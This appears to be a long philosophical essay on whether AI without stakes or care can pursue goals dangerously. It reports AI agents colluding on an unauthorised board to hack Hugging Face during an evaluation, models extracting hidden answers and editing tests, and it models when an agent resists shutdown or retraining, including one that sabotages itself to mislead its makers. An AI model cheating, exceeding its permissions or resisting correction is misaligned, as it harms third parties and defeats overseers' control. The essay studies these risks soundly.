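Boudry could drop the points and train the robot to follow the latest instruction. That would be closer to what he means by a conditional goal, and it might well work, but the robot's lack of a survival instinct does not guarantee that. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that the argument from instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. The cleaning robot, however, needs only a score and some ability to compare plans.

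### Paperclips for nothing

LeCun and Zador were trying to calm a fear of machines that want power, like the ones in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky's point does not depend on machines wanting power. A builder who drains a pond to make room for a car park may kill the newts in it without having anything against them. They die because they live where he wants to put the cars and he gives them no weight in his plan.

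The best-known example of this kind of harm is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom made famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This AI's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it might run a factory well. As it becomes more capable, it buys up steel and builds more factories to make more paperclips, and it treats people who want to turn it off as obstacles. Eventually it converts everything within reach into paperclips or the means of making them. It does this without malfunctioning, because its goal has no limit and it values nothing else.

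B. Scot Rousse, who wrote his doctorate under Dreyfus, sees the paperclip maximiser as an example of what computers lack, and calls it "a monster of instrumental rationality run amok". *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* (Rousse, 2026) describes a public conversation in July with the executive coach Banu Kellner, in which he said that today's AI systems can do astonishing things while remaining indifferent to whether any of it is worth doing. In his view, they are very good at answering "How?", but they cannot ask "Why?", meaning what they are doing something for the sake of.

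An office manager orders paperclips so that people can keep their papers together. She buys two boxes, or none if the office stops using paper. Nobody has told her a maximum, but she would find it absurd to fill the building with them. The maximiser has no such reason to stop, because it makes paperclips for no further purpose.

Rousse's reading adds something that the thought experiment doesn't require. A machine that cared passionately about paperclips and about nothing else would be just as dangerous as Bostrom's. Rousse, who says that drug cartels care about their operations, should agree. So caring about the task doesn't make an agent safe. The office manager is safe with paperclips because she cares about what they are for and about the people who work in the building.

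### A heartbeat without a patient

In *Who cares about a computation?* (2026), David Spivak, a mathematician and a friend of Rousse, tries to explain what care contributes. He supposes that a hospital puts a computer in charge of a patient and tells it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer could meet this requirement by installing a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient died.

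The hospital could add a condition, such as requiring the sound to come from the patient's chest, but the computer might then strap the device there. If the hospital also required a blood-oxygen reading, the computer might clip the sensor to a visitor's finger. Each new condition rules out one trick, and somebody has to think of the trick beforehand or learn about it afterwards.

A nurse who cares about the patient does not need the list. If she heard about the device, she would rush to the bedside to check on the patient. Spivak provisionally defines caring about something as seeing a possibility for it, such as a patient's recovery, and staying faithful to that possibility "beyond any particular model, measurement, or goal". He stresses that the nurse does not have a perfect objective in her head that the computer lacks. She uses the heartbeat as a sign of how the patient is doing, and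 when she learns that it no longer shows this, she stops trusting it and looks for a better sign.

Suppose the nurse's goal is to get the patient walking by Friday, and on Wednesday she realises that walking is damaging his hip. She adopted the goal because she cares about the patient, and she gives it up for the same reason. The computer has no reason for its goal. If someone has told it to get the patient walking by Friday, it succeeds if he walks on Friday, even if walking has damaged his hip.

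Spivak thinks the carer has to be bothered by the patient's condition as well as notice it, and helping the patient has to be her easiest way to stop being bothered. He imagines a future AI that looks after the servers it runs on. If it found it easier to silence a warning about a server than to repair the server, it would be no better than the computer with the heartbeat device. He suggests that evolution made our feelings hard to override because organisms that could easily ignore them did not last. He admits he does not know how to specify this for a machine.

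Spivak's computer is very like Jaeger's algorithm, since neither can go beyond the terms that people have given it. Jaeger infers that such a system is unlikely to escape our control, while Spivak infers that it may carry on after its instructions have stopped making sense. These inferences are compatible, because a system that cannot set itself a new goal could still do great damage in pursuing the old one.

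Care may not be the only way to get what Spivak wants from it. If the hospital told a current language model to look after the patient, rather than to detect a heartbeat, the model would probably reject the sound device, because it has learned from human writing what looking after a patient involves. It could also check whether the heartbeat reading agreed with other signs, and ask for help if it did not. This would be revising a measurement, though an enactivist could consistently say that the patient meant nothing to the model. The patient needs the model to do this reliably, including in cases unlike any it has learned about. Spivak explains why people do it so naturally and why nobody should assume that a machine will, but he does not prove that a system without care could not.

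Care doesn't guarantee good revisions either. School heads who care about their pupils still make them cram for tests that measure very little. Spivak himself distinguishes care from goodness, using the example of Hitler, who cared about a Germany without Jews. He argues that this project was bound to fail on its own terms, because Jews were not what was holding Germany back. That may be so, but it did not save the people the Nazis murdered. Someone with a terrible goal can still revise their methods very intelligently.

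Spivak's experience with language models also fits badly with the paperclip maximiser, which would have to keep pursuing its goal without supervision. He finds that as of 2026 language models do poor work unless he keeps checking on them, and that they never return to an abandoned project of their own accord. Yet he also says that computers can now pursue a goal despite setbacks if people set them to it. We cannot tell from a machine's indifference whether it will give up at once or never give up. To find out, we have to look at how its developers trained it and what software they built around it.

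### Would consciousness make a difference?

In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) argues that an AI's intelligence directly predicts existential risk and that its consciousness is roughly irrelevant. By consciousness he means felt experience, and by intelligence he means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Films often connect the danger of AI with the moment a machine becomes conscious, which he argues confuses the two. If someone made an existing AI system conscious without making it more intelligent, he says, the result might be a conscious being with the intelligence of a cockroach or a mouse, which could not wipe out humanity. He defines existential risk as requiring a dangerous objective as well as intelligence.

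He supports this with an example from Russell. Suppose you analyse a computer program and work out that running it will destroy humanity. If someone then tells you that running it will also produce a form of machine consciousness, you have no reason to change your prediction.

The example shows that an unconscious program is no safer than a conscious one that does the same things. But it assumes that an unconscious program can do those things, and perhaps it could not. VanRullen calls this possibility "conscious supremacy". If some advanced abilities depend on consciousness, then only conscious machines could reach the most dangerous levels of intelligence. He also considers that consciousness might reduce the risk by making empathy possible, but mentions an obvious counterexample: humans are conscious and have produced most of the existential threats so far.

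VanRullen is writing about felt experience, while the stakes argument is about having something to lose, but his reasoning carries over fairly well. If you learned that the program in Russell's example had nothing at stake, you would still expect it to destroy humanity. Jaeger's view is the counterpart of conscious supremacy, since he thinks that only living things can have the abilities that general intelligence requires. If he is right, a machine's indifference is reassuring because it is a sign that the machine lacks what it would need to be dangerous on its own. If he is wrong about the abilities, its indifference is no longer reassuring, even if he is right that nothing matters to the machine.

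The comparison is imperfect because giving a machine something to lose might give it a new reason to resist people, which felt experience alone would not necessarily do. Whether engineers should try to give machines something to lose is a separate question.

### What the two groups disagree about

Nobody discussed here claims that current machines care about what they do, and none of the reassuring arguments shows that indifference alone prevents harm. The disagreement is about two other things.

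One disagreement is over what a machine can do with a goal that people have given it. Jaeger thinks it can pursue the goal only within a frame that people have set, and that it will be unable to cope when the situation calls for a different one. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Russell think a sufficiently capable machine could keep pursuing the goal in situations that nobody foresaw, including attempts to correct or stop it.

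The two sides also disagree about how well people will choose the machines' goals and limits. LeCun and Boudry expect developers to build in safeguards and to keep control over which systems they copy. Russell expects them to keep specifying the wrong objectives, and Spivak's hospital shows how reasonable a wrong objective can look. This part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about what machines can do. It concerns the competence of engineers, companies and governments, so theories about life or care do not help much to resolve it.

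Whether things matter to a machine is relevant mainly to what it can do, and only if flexible, open-ended action requires that things matter to it.

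## Can a system pursue goals when nothing matters to it?

Someone who believes that a system cannot pursue goals dangerously if nothing matters to it has to explain why. Perhaps such a system has no goals. Perhaps it has goals but is too incompetent to pursue them in the open world. Or perhaps it is competent but has no initiative, so it does harm only when a person directs it to.

### Goals without stakes

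Like Jonas's torpedo, a heat-seeking missile that follows an aircraft through a turn has a behavioural goal, but nothing matters to it. The pilot is still in danger, so a system can do harm without an intrinsic goal.

People who worry about AI risk, however, are concerned about more capable systems than missiles. If the target's pilot releases flares, a missile may chase one, and it cannot decide to wait by the runway for the plane instead. It also has no model of itself, so it does nothing about a threat to its own operation unless an engineer has built in a response.

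A chess program can plan, since it compares long sequences of moves and replies, but it plans only within chess. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that an actual chess program has no information about the rest of the world, including the limits of its own workings.

The risk argument depends on a system that can plan across many kinds of situations and has a model of the world that includes itself. Neither ability obviously requires the system to have anything at stake. A delivery robot's map can show the robot's own position, and an AI agent can read a schedule that lists when its own process will end and take that time into account when it plans.

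Enactivists reply that the goals of such systems still belong to their designers. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe in detail what a system would need to have goals of its own. They first reject the idea that a goal is whatever state a system ends up in, because then no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die.

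The definition of a behavioural goal avoids this problem. If the missile hits a hillside, an observer can still say that it missed, because in other conditions its steering leads it to aircraft. But Barandiaran and Rama want a standard of failure that comes from the system, not from an observer.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in his favourite glass. He tries the fridge, the pantry, a shop and a café, then goes back to look for the glass. These searches serve a further end, because the drink makes him feel at home at the party, and habits like this one help to make him the person he is. Barandiaran and Rama think that goals ultimately serve to maintain such a web of habits, much as the reactions in a cell maintain the cell.

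They also describe how goal-directed behaviour unfolds. It has to start in relation to the goal. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to find it, though bending down to pick it up is goal-directed. The agent then corrects for disturbances and looks for another route if something blocks the way. If it succeeds, it moves on to another activity, and if it fails, it adjusts, tries something else or gives up. A broken washing machine that repeats the same cycle does none of this.

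An AI agent repairing a program meets more of these requirements than the missile does:

| Requirement | Homing missile | Agent repairing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects for small disturbances | Yes | Yes |
| Tries another strategy when something blocks the first | No | Often |
| Adjusts its approach after a failure | No | Often |
| Has goals that serve the upkeep of its own way of life | No | No |

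Barandiaran and Rama consider the last row decisive. They say that when a robot halts after finishing a task, an observer may call this a success, but it "remains indifferent to the robot". If they are right, the agent has no goals in their sense. But its persistence comes from the abilities in the other three rows, and that persistence would make the agent hard to stop.

It is also unclear what it means for a goal to belong to the designers. The missile's designers wanted it to hit aircraft. But an agent trained to make programs pass its developers' tests might learn to edit the tests. The developers caused this behaviour and may be to blame for it, but they did not want it. So even an agent with no goals of its own may not pursue the goals its developers intended.

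### Testing Dreyfus's prediction

If Dreyfus was right that machines without needs like ours cannot cope in open-ended situations, AI agents should fail before they can do much deliberate damage.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how difficult a task an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as a measure of its difficulty. METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

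$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the agent has an even chance of success, so $h$ is its 50 percent time horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. It usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

METR put the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR tested in March 2026. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and used estimates for the rest. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily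 on how the model's attempts to cheat were treated.

Even with these uncertainties, the results count against part of Dreyfus's view. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals new problems. An agent doing this has to work out which of many facts about the program matter. In Dreyfus's day, programmers made that judgement for the AI without acknowledging it.

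But METR's tasks are not very open. They are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can check whether the agent has succeeded, so somebody has already decided what counts as success. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments, while the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores in September, 99.9 percent and 62.7 percent.

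The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike. The higher score came from a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the information the model works with. The lower score is therefore fairer for comparing Astra with its rivals, but the higher score also helps predict what Astra can do, since its users will normally run it with supporting software.

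With the OpenAI features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine without needs will fail in any new situation. The foundation cautions that the puzzles are closed and deterministic and lack the open-ended complexity of the real world.

Agents do less well when success is hard to define. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished machine-learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, but they show that agents can do competent engineering without producing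 worthwhile research.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

Newer results show a similar weakness. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations on 20 November. METR had added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse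 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with figures on AI use inside Google and OpenAI. Agents succeeded 80 percent of the time on real internal tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16 minutes includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

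Part of this gap may come from how people measure task length. METR's estimates reflect how long skilled people take when they are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave agents doing three or four times worse than the benchmarks suggest.

Agents can still speed up research without a good researcher's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. This estimate relies on scores from well-specified tests. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment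 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What a Dreyfusian can still say

A follower of Dreyfus could concede that competence does not require care and still hold, as Lemelin does, that machines understand nothing. But they could no longer use Dreyfus's prediction to argue that machines are safe.

Dreyfusians could say instead that the machines borrow human care by learning from human writing what to attend to. This would explain why an agent planning a funeral asks about the family before the catering. It is a less natural explanation of Astra's success at abstract puzzles, because knowing what humans need is little help in solving them. A Dreyfusian could answer that people designed the puzzles and that developers choose what to reward in training.

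Even if the explanation is right, care borrowed from human writing does not make a model safe. That writing also describes what burglars and swindlers pay attention to, so a model that needs nothing itself could still learn from it which employee is likely to give away a password.

A Dreyfusian could also argue that agents still fail where they have to judge what is worth doing, and cite METR's useless AI-designed evaluations and the two rejected research results as evidence. On this view, scores on well-defined tasks will keep rising without showing that agents have this judgement.

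Agents may instead have poor judgement because they have had little useful feedback on it. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. For example, it may take years to find out whether a new research direction was worthwhile.

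Researchers could test these explanations against each other by having experts grade thousands of proposed experiments and training a model on the grades. If the model then designs experiments that other experts find useful, in fields the grades didn't cover, its earlier weakness was probably due to a lack of feedback. If it learns only to imitate the features that graders like, the Dreyfusian explanation becomes more plausible, though not proven, because the training method might be at fault.

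Safety also depends on which tasks the agents are good at. It is hard to judge whether a research idea is worthwhile, but easy to check whether a stolen password works. An agent could therefore be bad at choosing research projects and very good at breaking into computers. Even if Dreyfus was right about the hard cases, a machine may be competent enough to do serious harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

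A competent machine might still be safe if it never acted on its own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that tested their hacking skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August.

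METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also from August, describes the agents' conduct. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were motivated mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scoring worked, not by a plan to steal the answers.

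Even if the agents never chose a final goal for themselves, they showed initiative in choosing the means. OpenAI gave them an evaluation, and they found a harmful way to learn more about it. Similarly, a school might give a student an exam, and the student might decide, without any suggestion from the school, to break into the examiner's office to find out how the examiner awards marks.

METR's phrase about what motivated the agents can mean simply that the goal of learning about the scoring explains their actions, whether or not they cared about their scores. That goal could have been instrumental, because an agent that understands the scoring can get a better score. Or training might have made the agents seek out information about scoring for no further purpose. Either way, nobody at OpenAI wanted them to pursue it in a way that harmed Hugging Face.

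We can't infer from the incident how often agents will behave like this. A hacking test directs agents to break into systems, unlike a task such as answering questions about train times. About 500 of the agents did not join in. The agents were also exchanging messages, so the 700 that did join in may have influenced one another and can't be counted as 700 separate pieces of evidence.

METR had seen similar behavior on a smaller scale in its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of its prompts and other features of the setup can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ elsewhere. Still, in both cases, systems used forbidden means in tasks that people had given them.

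The break-in shows that agents can harm others while working on a task people have set, even if nobody told them to do the harmful part, but it is not evidence that the agents were protecting themselves. An enactivist who thinks these agents had nothing at stake should therefore reject the bridging premise.

### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

Perhaps a more intelligent agent would have asked whether learning about the scoring was worth attacking a company. Müller and Cannon argue that a general intelligence could ask such questions, and that the usual argument for existential risk doesn't account for this.

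They reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which they take to mean that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each.

One objection is that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, like ours but greater. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If so, the argument is invalid, because a key term changes meaning between its premises.

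Repairing the argument would require using "intelligence" in the same sense in both premises, but Müller and Cannon think this would make one of them hard to believe. If the word means general intelligence in both, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, because people can reflect on and revise their goals, and something more intelligent should be able to do so too. For example, a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor use of a life.

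If intelligence is instrumental in both, it is hard to explain how the machine gets out of control. A chess program plays extremely well but considers only what happens on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to see that electricity, computing power and its opponents' intentions also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame, and they regard it as a mark of general intelligence. An adult does this when she lets a small child win at chess because she remembers that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game.

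They then imagine a greatly improved Go program. In the usual story, it can realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why it could reach the first conclusion but not the second. Unless there is a good answer, a machine intelligent enough to escape control should also be able to question what it is doing.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine can consider both thoughts but need not accept both. It needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another. While it is deciding, it still has its old goal, so it will judge the new goal by the old one.

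Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching its goal to protecting ecosystems. It expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its current goal and a thousand if it switches, so keeping the goal is better by its own standard. Even if it understands ecology perfectly well, it finds no reason to switch.

Häggström describes one case in which a paperclip maximiser would change its final goal. A more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem protection as its new goal. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. Häggström accepts that a superintelligent AI can change its final goal, but he expects this only in unusual situations like this one.

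He applies the same reasoning to the Go program. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, then killing everyone has no negative utility for the program as long as it wins the same number of games. A program that assigned negative utility to killing everyone would be making a mistake, and a more intelligent program makes fewer mistakes. Humans change their goals more easily, but Häggström suggests this may be because we are confused about what we ultimately want.

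His argument would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them would make the agent act on them. He calls the combination of all three the Moral Realism Tall Order and is sceptical about it, but he does not rule it out. Even if it is true, people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour our survival. If only pleasure had value, for example, a superintelligence might replace us with something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

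Häggström admits that his defence is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what Müller and Cannon doubt. But he explains how a machine could consider every objection to its goal and still keep it. Müller and Cannon would have to show that a general intelligence must have some other standard to judge by. Their examples of human reflection do not show this, because the adult who lets the child win, for instance, already cares about the child's enjoyment.

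Language models differ from the machines in both papers. They have learned from human writing that promises matter and that some things are more important than winning a game, and can discuss these ideas at length. They may not have one fixed final goal for judging everything else. So an agent running on a language model might well stop and object to its task, as Müller and Cannon would hope. But it would object because its training had given it several standards, not simply because it was intelligent. A different training process could produce an equally capable agent that objected much less often.

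The Hugging Face agents also suggest that a system can widen its frame without giving up a harmful course of action. They went from the evaluation to how it was scored, and then to another company's computers. Müller and Cannon could reply that these agents were not general intelligences. They allow that there may be a range of cases between purely instrumental intelligence and unlimited reflection on goals, and they concede that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps even catastrophic, damage.

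Enactivists and followers of Dreyfus cannot easily use Müller and Cannon's argument as reassurance about today's AI systems. If Rousse is right that these systems cannot ask why a task is worth doing, they lack the kind of reflection that Müller and Cannon expect from a general intelligence.

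## What each view predicts when an agent faces shutdown

An agent that wants to go on existing and an agent that only wants to finish its work will both resist shutdown in many situations. To see where their behaviour differs, we can add a term to the coffee robot's calculation. The robot gained by resisting when $p(1-q)V$ was greater than $c$, where $p$ is the chance that someone switches it off, $q$ the chance that a replacement finishes the job, $V$ the score for delivering the coffee, and $c$ the cost of disabling the switch. Let $S$ be the weight the robot gives to its own continuation, whether or not any coffee arrives. Leaving the switch alone is then worth

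$$(1-p)(V+S) + pqV,$$

and disabling it is worth $V + S - c$. The robot gains by resisting when

$$p\left[(1-q)V + S\right] > c.$$

As before, let $p = 0.1$, $V = 1$ and $c = 0.02$, and suppose the replacement is perfect, so that $q = 1$. If $S = 0$, the left side is zero and the robot has no motive to resist. If $S = 0.5$, the left side is 0.05, which is more than 0.02. The robot then resists even though the replacement can deliver the coffee, because the replacement can't keep this particular robot running.

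A small $S$ may not show in behaviour. With a perfect replacement, the robot resists only if $S$ is above 0.2. A robot with $S = 0.1$ would let people switch it off and would seem to have no interest in surviving. But it would resist if someone made the switch easier to disable, lowering the cost to 0.005.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a more general result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in certain ways and that it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. He proves that the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably press the button if it prefers what it expects to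 happen after a press. The proof does not depend on why the agent has this preference, so it applies whether the agent values survival itself or only something else, such as coffee.

### Why an enactivist would object to S

The formula starts with an agent that already values something and adds its survival as another value. Enactivists think this order is wrong, because an agent has to be alive before it can value anything. Sugar, for example, is good for a bacterium because the cell has to keep rebuilding itself. On this view, a robot that isn't alive has no values to which $S$ could be added, and neither $V$ nor $S$ is a value of its own. A programmer who raises $S$ from 0 to 0.5 changes a number in the planning software but doesn't give the robot a life to lose.

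$S$ is also a poor measure of what is at stake for an organism. A honeybee usually dies when it stings a mammal, so its behaviour suggests that its $S$ is low when it defends the hive and higher when it flees from a bird. But an enactivist would say that it is equally a living self in both cases.

$S$ therefore captures only an effect on behaviour, which is how much a system will give up to keep running. This is enough to predict what the system will do, and an enactivist can accept the predictions without accepting that anything matters to the robot.

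### Four kinds of system

We consider four simplified systems. The first values its own continuation ($S = 0.5$) and nothing else, so it has intrinsic self-preservation in the behavioural sense. The second has only instrumental self-preservation, because it values its task ($V = 1$) and gives its own continuation no weight.

The third reproduces survival behaviour found in human text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains how this could happen. Most characters who say "I" in human writing have vulnerable bodies and finite lives, so a model that continues a human-like dialogue may respond to a threat as a person would. The paper holds that such a system acts but "doesn't act for itself", which is close to the enactivist view. It mainly concerns models trained only to continue text, and it leaves open how well the account fits the models people now use.

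The fourth system is a tool that only follows instructions and takes no step that they don't call for.

In the table, "unclear" means that the description of the system gives no clear prediction.

| Situation | Values its own continuation | Values only its task | Reproduces human survival behaviour | Only follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is unfinished and there is no replacement | Resists | Resists | Unclear | Unclear |
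| The task is finished | Resists | Accepts | Unclear | Accepts |
| An equally good replacement takes over | Resists | Accepts | Unclear; may resist more | Accepts |
| The owner keeps a copy | Unclear | Accepts if the copy will finish the task | Unclear | Unclear |
| The owner changes the goal but keeps the system | Accepts | Resists | Unclear | Accepts |
| The instructions include stopping | Resists | Accepts if its goal now includes stopping | Unclear; probably accepts | Accepts |
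| The owner shuts down another system | Does nothing | Resists if the task needs that system | Unclear; may resist | Does nothing |

If shutdown would leave the task unfinished, the expected loss is 0.05 for the first system and 0.1 for the second, both more than they would lose by resisting. The tool's behaviour depends on its instructions. If someone has told it to deliver the coffee "whatever happens", it may treat this as an order to disable the switch.

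**Finished task.** Once the coffee is on the table, the second system has no reason left to resist shutdown. Bostrom notes an exception: an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips might keep checking its count, as long as checking didn't use up anything it valued. If the coffee robot is 99 percent sure that it has delivered the coffee, shutdown puts at most 0.01 of its score at risk. With a 10 percent chance of shutdown, the expected loss is at most 0.001, far less than the 0.02 it would give up by resisting.

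Having a replacement removes the second system's motive to resist shutdown. It might make the third system resist more, because many stories are about people who resent losing their place to a rival.

**Copy.** A copy helps the second system only if someone will run it in time to deliver the coffee. If the copy stays in an archive, $q$ is still zero. Whether a copy helps the first system depends on what that system counts as itself. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* lists things a threatened character might try to save: the hardware, the process serving all current users, the single instance talking to one user, or a saved state that someone could restore later. A backup would be enough for a system that identified with its saved state, but not for one that identified with the running process. Having a copy doesn't settle how the tool should interpret its instructions.

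Suppose the owner plans to retrain the robot to make tea. The first system will still be running afterwards, so it has no reason to object unless it counts its present goal as part of itself. The second system will stop pursuing coffee, and unless something else takes over that work, retraining sets back its goal as much as shutdown would. The third system has learned from human writing about people who fight brainwashing and people who welcome a conversion, so it could resist or accept the change. The tool has no goal to defend beyond its instructions.

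**Stopping as an instruction.** Thorstad compares this case to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks. A request to stop can change what an agent prefers in two ways. It may be evidence that carrying on will go badly, perhaps because the cup is leaking on the carpet, and it gives an agent that respects people's wishes a new reason not to resist. If ignoring the request would lower the second robot's score by 0.3, the total penalty for resisting would be 0.32, and resisting would no longer be worthwhile. But this works only if training has given the robot a preference for respecting people's wishes. If it still values only delivered coffee, the words "stop when asked" change nothing, and they don't help with the first system either. A clear instruction may lead the third system to play the part of an obedient assistant.

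If the owner is about to switch off the coffee machine instead of the robot, the second robot has the same motive to protect the machine as it had to protect itself, because it needs both to deliver coffee. The first system has no motive to protect the machine unless it depends on it. An agent that protected another system of no use to its task would fit neither description, but the third system might do this because human writing contains many examples of loyalty and rescue.

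The third column is unclear throughout, which is a weakness of the role-play explanation. If it can explain both resistance and acceptance, neither result counts against it. But it does imply that behaviour should depend on how a situation is described. Suppose one notice reads "the process will end at midnight" and another reads "your execution is at midnight". The chance of shutdown, the replacement and the downsides of resisting are the same. If the first two systems understand both notices, they should respond to them in the same way, whereas the third may behave like a condemned prisoner after the second. It would count against the role-play explanation if behaviour changed with the replacement but not with the wording.

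The stakes argument alone does not predict which column an existing agent will resemble. Someone who also accepts the bridging premise must expect agents either to behave like the tool or to be too incompetent to resist effectively. If an agent planned its resistance well and nobody had asked it to resist, that would count against the combination, whatever caused the resistance.

### Preserving oneself and preserving one's goal

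Replacement and retraining separate the first two systems most clearly. As with Bostrom's chess program, a replacement preserves the goal and retraining preserves the system. If the chance of each event is again 0.1, the expected losses are:

| | Shutdown with a perfect replacement | Retraining with no replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Values its own continuation ($V = 0$, $S = 0.5$) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Values only its task ($V = 1$, $S = 0$) | 0 | 0.1 |

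Since resisting carries a penalty of 0.02, each system resists shutdown only in the cases where the other accepts it. Goal preservation, rather than survival, therefore distinguishes the instrumental view. An agent that values only its task protects itself as long as it is the best means to its goal, and stops when something else will serve the goal as well. Bostrom suggests that for software that can easily copy itself or move between machines, keeping the same goal might count as "a key aspect of survival".

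In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI that expects its programmers to replace it with one that has a similar goal. It may not care about being shut down. It might even malfunction on purpose so that the engineers shut it down and put more trust in its successor. Such an agent would pass any test that measured only resistance to shutdown, even though it was working against its makers.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists self-preservation and the preservation of final goals as separate instrumental goals. The scoring guide in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) combines them into one score from 1 to 10 for a model's attempts to maintain its operation, capabilities, values or goals. An agent that accepted shutdown but fought retraining could therefore get the same score as one that did the opposite.

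*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resisting shutdown to include pleading, bargaining, delaying and asking for backups or copies. It counts cooperating with a handover as graceful acceptance. These are reasonable categories of behaviour, but they don't correspond to motives. A coffee robot that leaves instructions for its replacement is accepting gracefully, and one that asks for a copy of itself to finish the delivery is resisting, though both may want only to get the coffee delivered.

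*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* casts doubt on the prediction about retraining. In an example from a discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the paper's view, she is never irrational, because on the first day she works towards her goal and on the second she no longer has it. A critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows her decision will prevent it.

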